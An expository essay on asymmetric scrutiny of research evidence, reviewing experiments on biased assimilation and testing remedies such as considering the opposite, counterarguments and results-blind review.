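# Accountability, considering the opposite and results-blind review as remedies for uneven scrutiny of evidence

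## What is asymmetric scrutiny, and how can a measure against it be tested?

Asymmetric scrutiny is the habit of checking a study harder, or rating its methods lower, because its result is unwelcome, meaning that it goes against what the evaluator believes or wants. Anyone who judges research can fall into this habit, from a journal reviewer to a voter reading the news. Two honest people with opposing views can read the same two studies, each look for faults mainly in the one they dislike, find some because most studies have them, and both conclude that the evidence supports their own view. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means rating studies that agree with one's view as better, so that mixed evidence seems to support that view.

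### The capital punishment experiment

The best-known demonstration of asymmetric scrutiny is an experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). From 151 Stanford undergraduates who had filled in a survey, the researchers chose 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one concluding that it does and the other that it does not. One study tracked murder rates over time, while the other compared states with and without the death penalty. For some students the over-time study found deterrence and the state comparison did not; for the rest, the researchers swapped the results. So if supporters of the death penalty preferred the pro-deterrence study, its method could not be the reason.

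Students first saw only a study's result. Then they read how the researchers had done it, what critics said about the method, and how the researchers replied. After that they rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was. Supporters of capital punishment gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 for its conduct and the anti-deterrence study −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. (Opponents thought little of either study, so their preference shows up as a milder dislike.)

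These ratings have held up well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave closely matched materials to 118 people online in 2014 and got almost the same gaps. A more famous claim from 1979, that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, has held up less well. Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked students to report how far their own views had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that calculated the change from attitudes measured before and after has found the camps moving apart. When they randomly varied how much evidence people read for each side, both camps moved towards the evidence, so people can evidently rate a study poorly and still learn from it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization does happen, but infrequently.

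Uneven scrutiny also appears outside the capital punishment debate. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments on political topics in which people judged practically identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. The average effect was a modest but consistent correlation of about .245, and it was about as large among liberals as among conservatives. Expectations can have a similar effect without politics. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people how they expected a study to turn out. Those whose prediction matched the result rated the methodology more highly.

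In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people arrive at low ratings of arguments. They had 54 students judge 14 short arguments, one for each side of seven issues, while a computer timed the reading. They asked the students to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, regardless of their own views. On five of the issues, students rated unwelcome arguments as roughly half as strong as welcome ones and took longer to read them. When students later listed the thoughts that a conclusion on these issues brought to mind, those who disagreed with it wrote down more refutations than those who agreed. Neither ratings nor reading times differed reliably on the other two issues, the death sentence for under-16s and random alcohol checks on drivers. Edwards and Smith propose that people deliberately search their memory for ways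 to refute an unwelcome conclusion, but take a welcome one more or less at face value.

### The asymmetry score

To say whether a remedy works, one needs a number that it is supposed to change. The natural choice is the gap in ratings:

*asymmetry score = rating of a method with a welcome result − rating of the same method with an unwelcome result*

A score of zero means that the result made no difference to the rating. The effect of a measure is then the change in that gap:

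*effect of a measure = score without the measure − score with it*

A positive effect means that the measure shrank the asymmetry. A negative one means that it backfired.

Greitemeyer's (2014) study of violent video games, *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, provides a worked example. He asked 662 students whether such games make players more aggressive, and classed the 397 who thought so as believers and the 265 who did not as sceptics. All of them read summaries of two invented studies, one that found more aggression and one that found no effect, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how convincing and how replicable it was. The quality rating is the average of these two ratings. The table compares the resulting scores with those for the capital punishment materials, which are based on ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study.

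| Experiment | Group | Welcome result | Unwelcome result | Asymmetry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord, Ross and Lepper, scale −8 to 8 | Supporters | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| | Opponents | −0.3 | −2.1 | 1.8 |
| Guess and Coppock's replication | Supporters | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| | Opponents | 2.25 | −0.56 | 2.81 |
| Greitemeyer, scale 1 to 7 | Believers | 4.71 | 3.21 | 1.50 |
| | Sceptics | 4.15 | 3.36 | 0.79 |

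The last two rows don't show that believers are about twice as biased as sceptics, because the two summaries differed in method as well as in result. One described an experiment with 273 people, in which those who had played a violent game behaved more aggressively afterwards. The other described an online survey in which 465 teenagers rated their own aggressiveness, and which found no effect. Even a reader with no opinion on the question might well prefer the experiment.

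If *d* is that neutral preference, the believers' score is their bias plus *d*, because the experiment had the result they welcomed, and the sceptics' score is their bias minus *d*, because the result was unwelcome to them. Adding the scores cancels *d*, provided that both groups see the same difference in quality between the methods, and leaves 1.50 + 0.79 = 2.29, or an average bias of about 1.15 points per group. We cannot tell how the 2.29 points divide between believers and sceptics. Greitemeyer acknowledges that the summaries varied in several ways, but replies that both sides leaned towards their own view. That reply is fair but limited to showing that *d* is not the whole explanation, because *d* alone would make one group's score positive and the other's negative, and both are positive.

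The same flaw could distort a test of a remedy. Suppose an instruction makes people read more carefully, and careful readers notice the weakness of self-reports more. Believers would then have a good reason to prefer the experiment more strongly, and their asymmetry score might rise even as their bias fell. Pairing each method with each result, as the 1979 experiment did, prevents this.

### Two ways for the score to fall

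A measure could cut the believers' score from 1.50 to 0.90, an effect of 0.60, in two ways. In the first, the welcome study's rating drops from 4.71 to 4.11 while the unwelcome study's stays at 3.21, because believers have started checking the study they like. In the second, the unwelcome study's rating rises from 3.21 to 3.81 while the welcome study's stays at 4.71, because believers have eased off on the study they dislike. The effect is the same size, but the practical consequences are very different. If the two studies share a serious flaw, extra checking of the welcome study gives evaluators another chance to catch it, whereas less checking of the unwelcome study removes a chance they had.

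The score alone cannot tell these apart, and nor can it say which rating was out of line in the first place. For that one needs a benchmark. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, got one by having some participants rate a study's quality before they knew whether its result suited their politics. With such a blind rating in hand, the score splits into two parts:

*asymmetry score = (welcome rating − blind rating) + (blind rating − unwelcome rating)*

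Suppose, for example, that readers blind to the results rated a method 4.0, while a believer rated it 4.71 when the results supported the belief and 3.21 when they contradicted it. The believer would have been 0.71 points more generous than the blind readers in the first case and 0.79 points harsher in the second. Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, call these components uncritical acceptance and defensive rejection, and suspect that they may have partly different psychological causes. If so, a remedy could reduce one without affecting the other.

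An asymmetry score of zero doesn't guarantee accurate judgment. A reviewer who gives every study the same mark, high or low, scores zero without distinguishing good methods from bad, because the score does not measure that ability. A more informative experiment varies the quality of the methods as well as the result, and checks whether strong methods get higher ratings than weak ones. Ditto and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more sensitive to the quality of an argument when they disliked its conclusion. If that holds for studies too, a measure that relaxes scrutiny of unwelcome results would make judgment more even-handed but less accurate.

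The score that remains after a measure is applied matters as much as the size of the drop, because a measure can overshoot. An evaluator anxious to seem fair might rate unwelcome studies higher than welcome ones. A measure that takes the score from 1.50 to −0.50 has an effect of 2.00, which looks better than the 1.50 from a measure that takes it exactly to zero.

### When extra doubt is reasonable

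Some extra doubt about surprising results is reasonable. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that violent games increase aggression, and assumes that half of all studies are flawed and equally likely to produce either result, while sound studies always get the right answer. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, this reader should put the chance that a study was flawed at 38% if it found an effect and at 71% if it found none. Edwards and Smith similarly argue that looking for a fallacy takes effort, which is worthwhile only where a fallacy is likely. They give the example of a psychologist who takes an experiment apart when it fails to show a well-known effect, but moves on when it succeeds. They add that this defence is only as good as the prior beliefs, which people do not always reach sensibly. Ditto and colleagues, answering critics who had raised the Bayesian objection,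 reply that Bayes' theorem is a rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence, not for judging the quality of that evidence. Someone who judged quality purely by fit with prior belief would reject the studies that could prove them wrong. The reply is strongest when people rate a design that they can read in full, since a sample of 273 is the same size whatever the result. Celniker and Ditto also found, across four studies with 4,010 participants, that what people wanted to be true biased their ratings independently of what they already believed, and no prior belief can justify that part. Still, these experiments rarely show how much of a given asymmetry score is unreasonable. Zero may not be the right target for every evaluator, and a measure that lowers the score may have removed some legitimate doubt along with the bias.

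### Direct and indirect tests

A direct test of a measure is an experiment on whether it reduces the asymmetry score. In the cleanest version, experimenters randomly assign evaluators to work with or without the measure, have both groups rate the same methods with welcome and unwelcome results, and compare the groups' asymmetry scores. An indirect test examines something else, such as another bias or how people think while they judge, so readers must infer the measure's effect on asymmetric scrutiny.

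Changes of opinion are a poor stand-in for the asymmetry score, as the video game study shows. When Greitemeyer asked participants whether the two summaries had changed their minds, believers said they were slightly more convinced that violent games increase aggression, and sceptics said they were slightly less convinced. But when he compared their stated beliefs before and after, on a scale from −5 to 5, the two groups had moved closer together. Believers went from 2.42 to 2.02, and sceptics from −0.97 to −0.65. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time. The correlation between how unevenly a person rated the studies and how far that person's belief moved was .02, effectively zero. A researcher who had recorded only the beliefs would have seen two groups converging and missed the uneven ratings. An unchanged belief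 doesn't prove bias either, as the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies political reasoning, points out. A person with good reasons for a firm belief can weigh a contrary study fairly and hardly change their mind.

Measures of thinking are more relevant, but they are also incomplete. It is encouraging if a remedy makes people read for longer and list more considerations on both sides, but in Edwards and Smith's experiment longer reading went with harsher treatment of unwelcome arguments. More thought reduces asymmetric scrutiny only if some of it goes to welcome arguments.

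The three measures that have attracted the most interest act at different points. The consider-the-opposite instruction acts on evaluators' thinking by asking them to imagine the contrary result or to think of reasons why their judgment may be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested it on biased assimilation itself. Accountability acts on incentives, because evaluators expect to have to justify their judgment to someone else. In the version of most interest, the audience is unknown, so evaluators cannot guess its views and simply adopt them. Results-blind review acts on the information shown. Reviewers judge the question and the methods without seeing the results, which also keeps a journal reviewer's preference for positive results from affecting the decision.

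## Does imagining the opposite result make people judge evidence more evenly?

In 1984, five years after the capital punishment experiment, Lord and colleagues published a test of two ways to correct the bias they had found. They told some people to be fair, and others to imagine that the study they were judging had come out the other way. Imagining the opposite made the ratings more even, and the appeal to fairness did much less. Lord and colleagues credit Francis Bacon with first noticing that people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, and they proposed that this failure underlies several biases in judgment. Their paper contains a direct test of this idea and an indirect one, which concerns how people check their impressions of someone's personality.

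### The capital punishment experiment with new instructions

To test this directly, the researchers repeated the 1979 experiment, again with people who held strong views on the death penalty. One group received no special instructions. Stafford's *How to overcome bias* (2017), a psychologist's account of the experiment, quotes the other groups' instructions.

Lord and colleagues told the fairness group to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror with a duty to weigh all the evidence impartially. They told the students in the consider-the-opposite group, without mentioning fairness, to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given equally high or low marks "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue".

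Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that murder rates fell after some states introduced it. A critic objects that other things changed in those states over the same years. The supporter may at first dismiss this because no study can control for everything. Told to imagine the opposite result, the supporter would then consider whether the same objection would have seemed fatal if murder rates had risen.

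According to Stafford, the students in the fairness group were as biased as those in the original experiment. Supporters of the death penalty thought the evidence favoured it, and opponents thought the evidence favoured abolition. Students in the consider-the-opposite group did not rate the studies they agreed with as better than the ones they disagreed with, and their views did not become more extreme, whichever evidence they read.

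How people rate the evidence matters more here than how their opinions change, because uneven ratings are a real problem. The polarization reported in 1979 has held up poorly in later studies, so an instruction that prevents it may be preventing something that rarely happens.

### Why the appeal to fairness did so little

Most people who rate a study unfairly do not think they are being unfair. An opponent of the death penalty who gives a low rating to a study that found it deters crime has usually noticed a flaw in the study, and the flaw is often real. If told to be unbiased, this reader checks the criticism, sees that it is sound, and concludes that the low rating was deserved. The reader never considers that they would have penalized the same flaw less, or missed it, in a study whose result they liked. The consider-the-opposite instruction prompts them to make that comparison.

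Edwards and Smith's experiment on arguments supports the same conclusion. Students who were asked to disregard their own views still gave lower ratings to arguments that contradicted those views on most issues.

Stafford presents the 1984 experiment as a test between two theories of bias. According to the motivational theory, people believe what they want to believe, so the remedy is to make them want the truth. If the cognitive theory is right, they already want the truth but fail to ask the right questions, and they need a better method. Stafford thinks the result supports the cognitive theory and sees it as good news about human nature.

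Research on paying people to judge well gives this reading some support. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review attempts to reduce many kinds of bias and find only weak evidence that financial incentives help. They suggest that money works when people know what to do but make too little effort, and can fail or even do harm when people don't know how to do better or are already trying. *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025) reports that incentives did not reduce people's tendency to see a cause where there is none, such as when a useless treatment seems to heal. This was true whether the incentives were introduced at the start of the task or just before the final judgment. The researchers then tried instructions that told people to find out how effective the treatment was and explained how to do it.

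The 1984 experiment is better evidence of which remedy works than of what causes the bias, and it doesn't rule out motivation as a cause. Telling people to be unbiased may not make them want the truth more, so the fairness group may not have tested the effect of stronger motives. A procedure can also counter wishful thinking. Someone who badly wants the death penalty to deter murder can accept a welcome study uncritically until an instruction prompts them to consider how they would have judged it had it found the opposite. Celniker and Ditto's finding that people's wishes bias their ratings independently of their beliefs suggests that such wishful thinking occurs.

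The design also can't show whether imagining the opposite result was what helped. One of the two instructions states a general ideal, while the other sets a concrete task to repeat at each step. Perhaps any concrete task would have helped, such as naming one strength and one weakness of every method. A fourth group given a task of that kind would have tested this.

### How the instruction might work

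The simplest explanation is that new reasons come to mind. People who like a result have little cause to look for faults in the method until they imagine the opposite result. *Reasons for Confidence*, a 1980 paper on why people are too sure of their answers, proposes a similar remedy for selective use of evidence. The researchers asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them estimate the probability that their choice was right. In the debiasing version, people also had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both answers, and rate the strength of each. The researchers expected this to reduce overconfidence. Axt and To report that listing reasons why one's answers might be wrong has reduced it.

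If the instruction works by making people think of new reasons, it should change a rating only when they had missed something about the study. For example, it should lower the rating of a welcome study with a hidden flaw, but not of one with an excellent method. People should also take longer over welcome studies and write down more criticisms of them.

Two of the three other possibilities Axt and To describe are averaging and uncertainty. People who consider two opposing outcomes may settle on a point between them instead of choosing one. Someone rating a study would then combine the rating that first came to mind with the one they would have given after the opposite result. Thinking about the opposite may also make people less sure, and unsure people tend to choose the middle of a scale.

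Both processes would shrink the asymmetry score, but in different ways. Suppose each is just strong enough to halve the score. The 1979 ratings, on a scale from −8 to 8 with a midpoint of 0, would then change as follows.

| Group and result | 1979 rating | After averaging | After a retreat to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, welcome | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Supporters, unwelcome | −1.6 | −0.83 | −0.80 |
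| Opponents, welcome | −0.3 | −0.75 | −0.15 |
| Opponents, unwelcome | −2.1 | −1.65 | −1.05 |

The supporters' ratings can't distinguish averaging from uncertainty, because they lay almost equally far on either side of the middle of the scale. The opponents' ratings would distinguish them, because opponents disliked both studies. Averaging would make opponents harsher on the study with the welcome result, whereas uncertainty would make them kinder to it.

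If reviewers average their judgments of a method over both possible results, they can still tell good methods from bad as long as the bias is about equally strong for both kinds, because a strong method will still get a higher average mark than a weak one. If the instruction to imagine the opposite result instead moves their marks towards the middle, strong and weak methods get more similar marks. Reviewers then judge more evenly but are worse at telling good methods from bad.

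Axt and To's last possible explanation is that people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine it. An opposite result that comes readily to mind would then seem more plausible, and the original result would have less influence on their judgment. By the same reasoning, trying to imagine an opposite that is hard to picture could convince people that they were right all along.

The alternative people consider may not have to be the opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed in *Multiple Explanation* that any plausible alternative will do, because considering one leads people to imagine several. They tested this idea in three experiments in which people explained hypothetical outcomes. It matters for research findings that have no clear opposite. The opposite of "the death penalty deters murder" could be that it increases murder or that it makes no difference. Someone who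 finds an increase absurd might benefit more from imagining no difference. Axt and To likewise suggest that considering an alternative may suit cases where the opposite is implausible or where people hold only mild beliefs.

Nobody has established which of these processes produced the even ratings in 1984, and more than one may have been at work. The wording of the instruction fits averaging fairly well, since people had to compare two ratings but did not have to give reasons. Many later versions do require reasons. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), on how people present themselves when an algorithm assesses them, includes an experiment with 2,321 participants in which one group had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. In the same prompt, they were also told to be as unbiased as possible and to see themselves as a judge or juror. The prompt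 therefore combined the instruction that worked in 1984 with the one that didn't, and added a writing task. Such a prompt may be useful, but its results are weak evidence about the original instruction.

### A blind review in the imagination

In results-blind review, reviewers don't know a study's result, so they cannot mark the study down for it. The consider-the-opposite instruction is meant to provide the same benefit when reviewers already know the result. They imagine that the same method had produced the opposite result and check whether their rating of the study would change.

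The imagined version has a weakness that hiding the results avoids: reviewers have to predict their own reactions. Call the difference that they admit to the *admitted gap*. It is the number of points by which they think they would have changed their rating if the result had been on the other side. Suppose that they then correct by half that amount, which is what splitting the difference means. The welcome study goes down by half the admitted gap and the unwelcome study goes up by half, so that

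*new asymmetry score = old asymmetry score − admitted gap*

The 1979 supporters had a score of 3.1. Admitting to the full 3.1 points would reduce it to zero, while admitting to one point would leave 2.1. If a reviewer sincerely answers "I would have rated it just the same", they admit to no gap and the instruction doesn't change their score. Admitting to more than 3.1 points would push the supporters' score below zero, in favour of unwelcome results.

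On this account, the students in 1984 must have been fairly good at recognising their own unevenness once someone asked about a particular study. That is surprising, since they presumably thought of themselves as fair. But the question may be easier to answer honestly than "Are you biased?" because one can answer it by considering a specific sample, comparison and criticism, without judging one's own character.

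Even a reviewer who imagined the opposite result perfectly would not quite reproduce a blind rating, because a blind reviewer has no result to consider. Take the believer from the earlier example, who rates a method 4.71 with a welcome result and 3.21 with an unwelcome one. Averaging the two ratings gives 3.96 whatever the study found, so the asymmetry score is zero. If blind readers rate the method 4.0, the two procedures agree almost exactly. But if blind readers rate it 4.6, nearly all of the believer's bias is harshness towards the unwelcome result, and averaging gives the method a lower rating than it deserves.

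### Testing impressions of personality

The other experiment in the 1984 paper concerns a bias in how people look for evidence, not in how they rate it. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, had shown this bias in four studies. They gave women a hypothesis about a person they were going to interview, either that the person was an extravert or that the person was an introvert, and let them choose the questions. The women preferred questions that would bring out evidence for their hypothesis.

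Such questions can make almost any hypothesis look true. An introvert who is asked what they enjoy about parties will probably think of something, and the interviewer will conclude that they are an extravert. To test the hypothesis, the interviewer has to ask questions that introverts and extraverts would answer differently.

Lord and colleagues again found that considering the opposite corrected the bias better than asking people to be fair and unbiased. They also prompted such thinking without asking for it, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. In a task like Snyder and Swann's, for instance, a description of a typical introvert would remind people testing for extraversion what they might be overlooking.

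This experiment tests asymmetric scrutiny only indirectly. Its participants had no political stake in whether a stranger was outgoing, and they were choosing questions, not evaluating someone else's work. It does show that considering the opposite works on more than one kind of task, as one would expect if several biases arise because people fail to think of the opposite. It also suggests that a form's layout can have some of the same effect as an instruction, which would help organisations whose reviewers skip the instructions.

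### How far can the 1984 result be trusted?

Lord and colleagues report a total of 150 participants in the two experiments. An even split between the experiments, and then among three instructions, would put 25 people in each group. The margin of error would then be about ±0.4 standard deviations for a group's average asymmetry score and nearly ±0.6 for the difference between two groups.

Margins that wide are a reason for caution about both the success of considering the opposite and the failure of the fairness instruction. Stafford writes that the consider-the-opposite group completely overcame the bias, but a group this small could retain a moderate bias that the statistics fail to pick up. Axt and To say only that the prompt weakened the bias, which is safer. The fairness instruction may also have had a small benefit that the experiment could not detect. Lord and colleagues summarize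 their result as a comparison, saying that considering the opposite had the greater corrective effect.

The students may also have worked out what the researchers hoped to see and obliged them, which psychologists call a demand effect. Lord and colleagues considered this and describe the fairness instruction as the more "demand-laden" of the two. It tells people outright that the researchers want unbiased answers. If the students had only been trying to please, it should have worked at least as well as the instruction to consider the opposite.

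This is a good argument, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. A student who wants to please the experimenter has to know which ratings would do so, and "be unbiased" doesn't specify them. The consider-the-opposite instruction comes close to specifying them by implying that the result should make no difference to the ratings. A student could comply by giving both studies similar ratings without thinking any harder about either. The version that relied on materials is less open to this objection because it made no explicit request, but it addresses a different bias. Varying the quality of the methods would help here too, because students who were only evening out their ratings would rate a strong and a weak method alike.

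The choice of participants also limits the result. Students with firm opinions on the death penalty are good subjects for showing a bias, but they are not professional reviewers. Experts know more about what can go wrong in a study, so they can find more flaws in a welcome result when instructed to look for them, but they can also build a case against an unwelcome result more easily. They may also have built their careers on a conclusion, which could make it harder for them to admit how differently they would have treated its opposite.

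A direct replication of the first experiment, with the same kind of materials and all three instructions, would answer some of these questions, but none appears to have been published. Guess and Coppock's replication of the 1979 study confirmed that the bias exists but did not test the remedy. Other researchers have used versions of the instruction against overconfidence, hindsight bias and other errors, and Axt and To call it widely successful. That makes the 1984 finding more believable, but almost all of this support is indirect. The main evidence that imagining the opposite result makes people rate studies more evenly is still one small experiment from 1984.

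## When does considering the opposite fail?

Since 1984, researchers have tested versions of the consider-the-opposite instruction on judgments about car prices, supplier ratings, murder suspects and false news. It has often helped, but in some experiments it did little, and in one it made the bias worse. The later experiments described here all test its effect on asymmetric scrutiny indirectly, though some come closer than others. They also vary things that the 1984 experiment did not, such as how many reasons people must give and who supplies them.

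### Estimates pulled towards a number

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number that someone has just considered, even an irrelevant one. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), cites earlier work in which neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning reduced anchoring. They argue that a suggested number brings to mind facts that fit it, so the remedy is to make people think of facts that count against it.

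To test this, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to garages and dealerships and asked 60 mechanics and dealers what it was worth. He told half of them that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and the other half about 5,000. He also told half of each group that a friend thought his figure was too low or too high, and asked them for reasons the figure might be wrong.

Experts who were not asked that question valued the car at 3,563 marks on average if they had heard the high figure and 2,520 if they had heard the low one. Among experts who had argued against the figure, the gap was 347 marks instead of 1,043. This two-thirds reduction barely reached statistical significance, with only 15 experts in each group. It is also unclear how much of the reduction the arguments caused, because the experts had just heard that a friend disagreed with the figure, and some may have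 taken the friend's opinion into account.

In a second experiment, which didn't involve a friend, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students how likely two political events were, one of them a win for Chancellor Kohl in the next German election. Before each estimate, the students considered a figure of 20% or 80%, which they believed was chosen at random. One group then listed three arguments that the events would happen, another listed three that they would not, and the rest listed none. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations above or below the average.

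| Arguments listed | Estimate after 80% | Estimate after 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| For the event | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Against the event | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

Arguments for the event raised both estimates, and arguments against it lowered both, but neither reliably changed the gap between them. A review form could fail in the same way. If every reviewer has to list three weaknesses, marks for welcome and unwelcome studies may fall by the same amount, leaving the asymmetry score unchanged. To shrink the score, reviewers would have to list weaknesses in a welcome study and strengths in an unwelcome one.

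Mussweiler and colleagues see one advantage of considering the opposite as being that people need not know which way they are biased. But in both their experiments, the experimenter chose which side people argued. Reviewers working alone would have to figure out which way they lean.

Even well-aimed arguments can overcorrect. Students who argued against the event after seeing 80% ended up at −0.26, and students who argued for it after seeing 20% ended up at 0.12. The high number now went with the lower estimate, by 0.38. With ten students in each group, this could be chance. Still, Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that people who wrongly think something has biased them may make an accurate judgment less accurate by considering the opposite.

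*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong, 2024) used a task closer to a reviewer's. In the larger of two experiments, 406 people with experience of evaluating suppliers rated a company's recent cost, quality, service and delivery from 1 to 9. Everyone saw the same recent record, but the company's past score for cost was 8 for some participants and 2 for others. Before rating the company, some participants had to give two reasons why the past score was too high or too low.

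When people were not asked to give reasons against the score they had seen, those who had seen the high score rated the company's current cost performance at 6.21, and those who had seen the low score rated it at 4.58. Giving reasons against the high score lowered the cost rating to 5.75 and also lowered the quality rating, but barely changed the ratings for service and delivery. Giving reasons against the low score did not reliably raise any of the four ratings. Wong therefore recommends the technique only for inflated ratings. If the same pattern held when people evaluate studies, the instruction would make them less likely to accept welcome results uncritically, but no less likely to reject unwelcome ones defensively.

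However, the data don't establish such a pattern. After people gave reasons against the low score, the ratings for quality and delivery rose by 0.37 and 0.36 points, not much less than the 0.46-point drop in the cost rating that Wong counts as a success. Wong also found no statistically significant evidence, for any of the four ratings, that the effect of the old score depended on the debiasing technique. The instruction may well have had a small effect in both directions, which groups of about 70 people were too small to detect consistently.

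### Criminal investigations

Detectives with a suspect in mind, like reviewers with a favourite theory, must judge new evidence when they already have a conclusion. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes two experiments on this by Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth. Participants read a police file and named a suspect halfway through. Nearly all picked the obvious one and tended to stay with that choice, even though the second half of the file pointed to a stronger suspect. In the second experiment, some participants had to say why their suspect might be innocent, which reduced the bias.

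O'Brien's study is one of the indirect tests closest to asymmetric scrutiny, because its measures included how people interpreted ambiguous evidence and which leads they wanted to follow. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) highlights another of O'Brien's findings, that arguing against one's own hypothesis reduced the bias but merely coming up with alternative hypotheses did not. This makes sense, since a detective can list other suspects without re-examining the case against the first.

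O'Brien's result also makes a more recent success harder to interpret. In *Have you considered the opposite?*, Fahsing, Rachlew and May (2023) gave 100 sworn police officers either a consider-the-opposite instruction or no further instructions, and report a promising effect on the alternative hypotheses the officers came up with. But this is an indirect test that covers only the first step, thinking of other explanations. It did not check whether the officers would weigh evidence for those explanations fairly, and O'Brien's result suggests that thinking of an explanation does not guarantee this.

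Lenz and colleagues did ask participants for a final judgment. They recruited 293 current and future German police officers, most of them still in training, and gave them a case based on a murder in the Dutch town of Schiedam. A court had convicted an innocent man, who was exonerated only when the killer confessed years later. Participants first either named the most likely suspect or sketched two scenarios for what had happened. Then they learned that the innocent man had clocked out of work so late that he would have had at most seven minutes to commit the crime. Half of them listed ways this evidence supported their first analysis, and the other half listed ways it contradicted it.

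Looking for contradictions made no difference to how guilty participants thought the man was. Average ratings in the four groups ranged from 42 to 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. However, participants instructed to look for contradictions were more likely to propose next steps that would test an assumption critically.

That second result is weaker than it sounds. The effect on critical testing disappeared when the researchers analyzed only the 237 participants who had followed their instructions properly. If the instruction worked, its effect should be at least as strong in this group. The proposed steps were also difficult to score. Two coders who independently classified a sample of them agreed on only 56%.

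The failure to change guilt ratings isn't conclusive either. In a pilot study, people who had read only the incriminating first part of the case gave the man an average rating of 51, not reliably higher than their rating for an unknown perpetrator, so there may not have been much bias to remove. Lenz and colleagues say several earlier experiments on competing scenarios had the same problem, and they describe the record as mixed. One study by Eric Rassin found that a mild prompt to weigh evidence against several hypotheses reduced bias, but a later experiment did not replicate this. In another study, asking people to falsify their verdict left their view of the defendant's guilt unchanged, although they considered exonerating evidence more.

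Some researchers have tried to change the investigators' task instead of their thinking. In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2018), 60 Swedish police officers read 12 scenarios. In some they decided whether to apprehend the suspect, and in others they learned what a colleague or a prosecutor had decided. They then prepared interrogation questions and rated how trustworthy the suspect's denial or confession was. Across this experiment and two with students, participants presumed more guilt in their questions when the suspect had been apprehended, and trusted the suspect's answers less.

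The trustworthiness ratings resemble ratings of a study's methods, because the same statement was trusted less once the suspect had been apprehended. One remedy was to have someone other than the interrogator decide about the apprehension. The other was to let interrogators choose questions from a prepared list, so that they didn't have to invent questions and check them for bias at the same time. Neither is a version of considering the opposite, but Lidén and colleagues conclude that both have some potential, especially the list. The comparison between one's own decisions and other people's is unavoidably flawed, because officers who decide for themselves will tend to apprehend the suspects who look guilty to them, and so would have some reason to treat those suspects with more suspicion.

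### Writing counterarguments or reading them

People who struggle to think of reasons against their own view might benefit from being given some. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) compared giving people such reasons with asking them to think of their own. Participants read about a study which suggested that firefighters who take risks are better at their job, then learned that the researchers had made it up. The main analysis covers only the 251 of 366 participants who still viewed risk-taking more favourably than they had at the start.

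Some participants had to write at least three arguments for the opposite view, that cautious firefighters do better. Others read three such arguments and had time to think about them. A third group read an explanation of how beliefs can outlive the evidence for them, and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 7, the control group ended up 1.19 points above its original opinion. The group that wrote arguments ended up 0.78 points above its original opinion, and the group that read the explanation ended up 0.76 points above. The group that read arguments ended up 0.12 points below, which is close to a complete correction.

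The benefit over the control group was 0.43 standard deviations for writing arguments and 1.36 for reading them. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people were unwilling to put effort into writing arguments or found it difficult, but they did not measure either.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well the supplied arguments corrected for the false study. Most participants had probably never thought about what makes a good firefighter, so three good arguments for caution would have pushed almost anyone in that direction, whether or not the false study had misled them. Average opinion can return to its starting point because people have discounted the false study or because the new arguments have offset its effect, and it looks the same in both cases.

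This limits what the experiment can show about uneven scrutiny, which it tests indirectly. In the capital punishment experiment of 1979, every student read critics' objections to both studies, and the ratings were still lopsided. Readers can apparently take supplied criticisms seriously when they dislike a result and dismiss them when they like it. Supplying criticisms ensures that reviewers know about a flaw, but they still have to decide how much it matters.

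### When asking for more reasons backfires

Thinking of ten reasons against a view can weaken it less than thinking of two. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found this when studying hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows how it turned out. The usual remedy is to think of ways things could have gone differently. When the researchers asked for many such thoughts, the known outcome came to seem more inevitable.

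Their explanation is that people draw conclusions from how hard it is to think of reasons, as well as from the reasons themselves. Two reasons against their own view usually come easily, which suggests there are plenty more. Someone who has to produce ten may get stuck after four. They may then take the difficulty as a sign that few good reasons exist, and so that they were right, rather than as a sign that ten is a lot to ask for.

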